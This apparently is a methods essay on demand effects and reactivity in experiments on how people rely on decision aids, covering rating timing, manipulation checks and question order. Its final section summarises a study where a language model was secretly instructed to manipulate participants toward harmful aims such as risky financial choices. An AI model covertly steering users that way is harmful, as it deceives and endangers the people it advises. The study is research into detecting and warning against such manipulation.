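Participants who guess an experiment's purpose do not always go along with it. Orne suspected that cues work best when they are not obvious, because people who are fully aware of what a researcher expects may lean the other way to be honest. A participant who realises that the experimenters expect her to abandon a failing aid might therefore keep following it. Since the bias could run in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

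Recent experiments have found less compliance than Orne's account would suggest. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Some read that the researchers expected them to give more than usual, and 57% of this group later said the hypothesis was that people would give a large share. Only 14% of those who read nothing about the hypothesis said the same. But the first group gave 35 cents on average and the second gave 32 cents, a difference that was not significant. Telling participants the hypothesis also made no significant difference in a moral dilemma or in an exercise about attitudes to groups.

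Across the three experiments, participants who learned that the researchers expected an increase moved in that direction by 0.07 standard deviations. This equals between one and two points if people's reliance on an aid has a standard deviation of 20 points. Woodley and colleagues also summarise an earlier meta-analysis that found an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 4 points on the same scale, mostly in studies of students who took part in person. The 12 points in the constructed example are much more than participants' wish to please the researchers would normally produce.

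The exceptions include earlier experiments with economic games that Woodley and colleagues describe, in which telling people outright that they would be doing the researchers a favour shifted behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. Asking people to rate accuracy is much less direct.

### Changing how people do the task

Asking participants about an aid's accuracy may lead them to check the aid more carefully, even if they have no interest in pleasing anybody, because they hadn't thought about its accuracy before. Telling people a hypothesis about sharing money doesn't test for this effect, because it gives them no new reason to examine anything.

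Psychologists use the term *reactivity* for cases where measuring something changes it. They have studied it mostly with confidence ratings, in which people say how sure they are of their own answers. *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?* describes an experiment in which two groups worked on 20 items from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. The group that rated its confidence after each item got more items right.

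Other studies have found the opposite effect or none. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* reports that senior managers did worse on the 36-item version of the same test when they rated their confidence. It also describes research in which ratings helped people who were already confident and harmed those who weren't. In the three-year study of schoolchildren, confidence ratings did not change test performance. An average effect near zero could hide gains for some people and losses for others.

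One experiment suggests that a single word in a rating question can change how people perform. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) compared people who rated their confidence with people who rated something irrelevant to the task. A third group gave the irrelevant rating with the word "confident" added to it. The word itself seemed to change performance, since it had an effect even when people did not have to reflect on their answers. Leaving the word out of the confidence rating removed the effect. It is still unknown whether "accurate" or "error" has a similar effect on users of an aid.

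Questions that researchers ask only to confirm that an experiment has worked can also cause reactivity. Such a question, called a manipulation check, might ask participants whether they noticed that one aid was less reliable than another. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, argue that these checks can prompt thoughts that participants would not otherwise have had, and so amplify or undo the effect under study.

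Regular ratings over several days raise the same concern. In *From Perception to Action* (2026), people used a chatbot with features meant to make them more aware of its energy use, and rated their awareness every day. The paper acknowledges that the daily question may itself have increased their awareness. Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose and chosen the energy-saving mode more often than they normally would.

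### Correcting an aid is different from rating it

Correcting a system's errors during the task did lower participants' accuracy ratings in one experiment. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds. A simulated system had drawn boxes around the human faces, and its results were right for 80% of the photographs overall. Some participants only said whether each result was right. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed that the system would learn from their corrections.

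The people who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that these people remembered the errors better because errors took more effort to deal with than correct results.

The experiment does not show the effect of asking for ratings, because both groups estimated the system's accuracy after every round. Both groups also had to judge every result, so it was obvious to everyone that the study was about accuracy. Giving a rating takes the same effort whether the aid has just been right or wrong, whereas only errors need correcting.

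The evidence about corrections has also weakened. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, extended the face experiment to separate the effect of making corrections from that of believing the system learns from them. Among 107 people, some of them from the original study, the belief made no difference. Corrections had a borderline effect on estimated accuracy (p = 0.050) and no significant effect on trust, although the paper's abstract describes both as lower. In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a system that classified textbook passages, and giving corrections did not detectably affect either rating.

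How the ratings changed over time may matter more here. The systems' accuracy was 80% in every round, but estimates fell between the first and last rounds in the face task and rose in both text tasks. The rise occurred even among participants who had no reason to think that the system would update. People who answer the same question three times may feel they should report some change. But that would not explain why ratings fell in one task and rose in the others, and participants may instead have been getting used to the system. A group that rated the system only after the last round would have helped to settle this, but none of the experiments had one.

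### What researchers lose by waiting until the end

A single rating after the last decision can't influence any decisions, and Jones and colleagues used this timing with the assistant that was always wrong. But participants then have to remember how the aid did, and they may give too much weight to recent or memorable errors.

In the 60-case example, the aid is right on 42 cases, or 70%. A participant who gives a final rating of 70% may have kept good track of the whole record, or she may have forgotten the first block and overestimated the aid's 60% accuracy in the other two. A rating after each block would distinguish these possibilities.

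Asking at the end how the aid changed can recover some of this. After the last round of the 2020 face experiment, participants rated how the system's accuracy had changed. On average, their answers were most positive when the system had improved from 70% to 90% and most negative when it had declined from 90% to 70%. But they had already estimated its accuracy three times and could remember those figures, so someone who had never thought about the question might do worse.

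Some findings also require a rating before each decision, rather than a single rating at the end. Srinivasan and Thomason compared trust after one case with behaviour on the next, and found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then used the ratings to decide when to help, for instance by showing reasons to doubt the AI's answer to people who had just reported high trust.

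The choice therefore depends mainly on what the researchers want to measure. If it is how people use an aid, they should ask at the end. If it is how opinions develop, they have to ask along the way, and should be cautious about treating the decisions in between as ordinary use. (The skin-lesion study asked after every case, which suited its purpose, since it was about the ratings themselves. The early questions in the face-matching study may have affected the decisions that followed.)

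### Ways to limit the leak

The most common precaution is to ask the same questions at the same points in every condition. This is worth doing because otherwise the groups would differ in both the aid and the questions. But the same question can affect the groups differently. In the constructed example, the researchers would still have found a fall of 18 points instead of 6 if everyone had rated the aid on the same schedule, because people whose aid got worse could learn more from being asked.

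Asking only a random half of participants for ratings lets researchers measure how the questions affect behavior, and leaves the other half unaffected. The main drawback is that detecting a small effect takes many participants. Researchers who don't need to know the size of the effect can instead have one group make decisions without giving ratings, and a separate group go through the same procedure and rate the aid at several points. The questions then can't influence the first group's reliance on the aid, but the researchers can't tell whether the individuals who thought less of the aid also followed it less.

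A variation avoids repeated questions by having each person rate the aid only once. Suppose 300 people use the aid in three blocks, and each rates it after a randomly chosen block. The researchers can see how average opinion changes, and they can use every decision a person made before her rating. If estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, each block's average has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to detect a large change in opinion but not a subtle one.

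Neutral filler questions can make the purpose less obvious. Participants might rate the clarity of the instructions and the layout of the screen as well as the aid's accuracy. Fillers are easy to add, but participants still answer the accuracy question and may then start checking the advice. Fillers also need careful wording, since even an irrelevant question can have an effect if it contains the wrong word, as Double and Birney found.

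Finally, researchers can ask participants what they thought the experiment was about before debriefing them (explaining its real purpose). This may help to detect a leak, though it can't prevent one. In one of Orne's early studies, only participants who could state the hypothesis showed the predicted effect. Such a pattern suggests a leak but doesn't prove it, because people may also guess the hypothesis from their own behaviour. For example, a participant who stopped following the aid halfway through could infer that it was meant to get worse. In the money-sharing experiment, by contrast, most people who read that the researchers expected generosity could identify the hypothesis, but this hardly changed what they did.

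Participants may also hide what they know. Orne described a "pact of ignorance", in which participants don't want to spoil the study by admitting that they saw through it and researchers don't want to lose the data. *The good-subject effect* (2008) likewise found that questions about suspicion may fail to reveal what participants knew beforehand. An open question such as "What do you think this study was testing?" is better than "You didn't notice anything unusual, did you?", but it won't identify everyone who saw through the study.

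### Putting questions before a reveal

When an experiment involves deception, the order of the final questions matters too, because a participant can't give an uninformed answer after learning the truth. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, provide a good example. Their 488 participants asked a language model for advice without knowing that it had instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim, such as taking high risks with money. About half saw warnings during the conversation that pointed out its manipulative tactics. The questions came in this order:

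1. Before the conversation, participants rated how true they thought eight statements were and how confident they felt about each. They then answered other questions and chose a topic.
2. After the conversation, they rated again the one statement that it had concerned.
3. They rated the assistant and its advice, including how accurate the advice was.
4. They wrote what they thought the assistant had been trying to achieve.
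5. The researchers revealed its hidden aim, and participants rated the advice again.
6. The researchers explained the full purpose of the study.

Participants who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the assistant's aim. The order protects this result in several ways. The initial ratings covered eight statements, so nobody could tell in advance which one would matter, and the other questions put some distance between those ratings and the conversation. Participants also guessed the assistant's aim before the researchers revealed it. (For people who had seen the warnings, this was not a naive guess.)

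The second rating of the advice is harder to interpret. Participants gave it right after the researchers disclosed the manipulation, and they answered the same questions as before, so they could easily have felt that they were supposed to lower their ratings. Researchers could measure the effect of this repetition by having a randomly assigned group rate the advice only after the disclosure.

Before the conversation, participants rated whether AI assistants are generally honest about what they are trying to do, which may also have revealed something about the experiment's design. Smith and colleagues needed this rating to measure whether the experience changed people's general trust in AI. Both groups gave it, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But the question could have put participants on their guard, in which case people who had never seen it might have been easier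 to manipulate.
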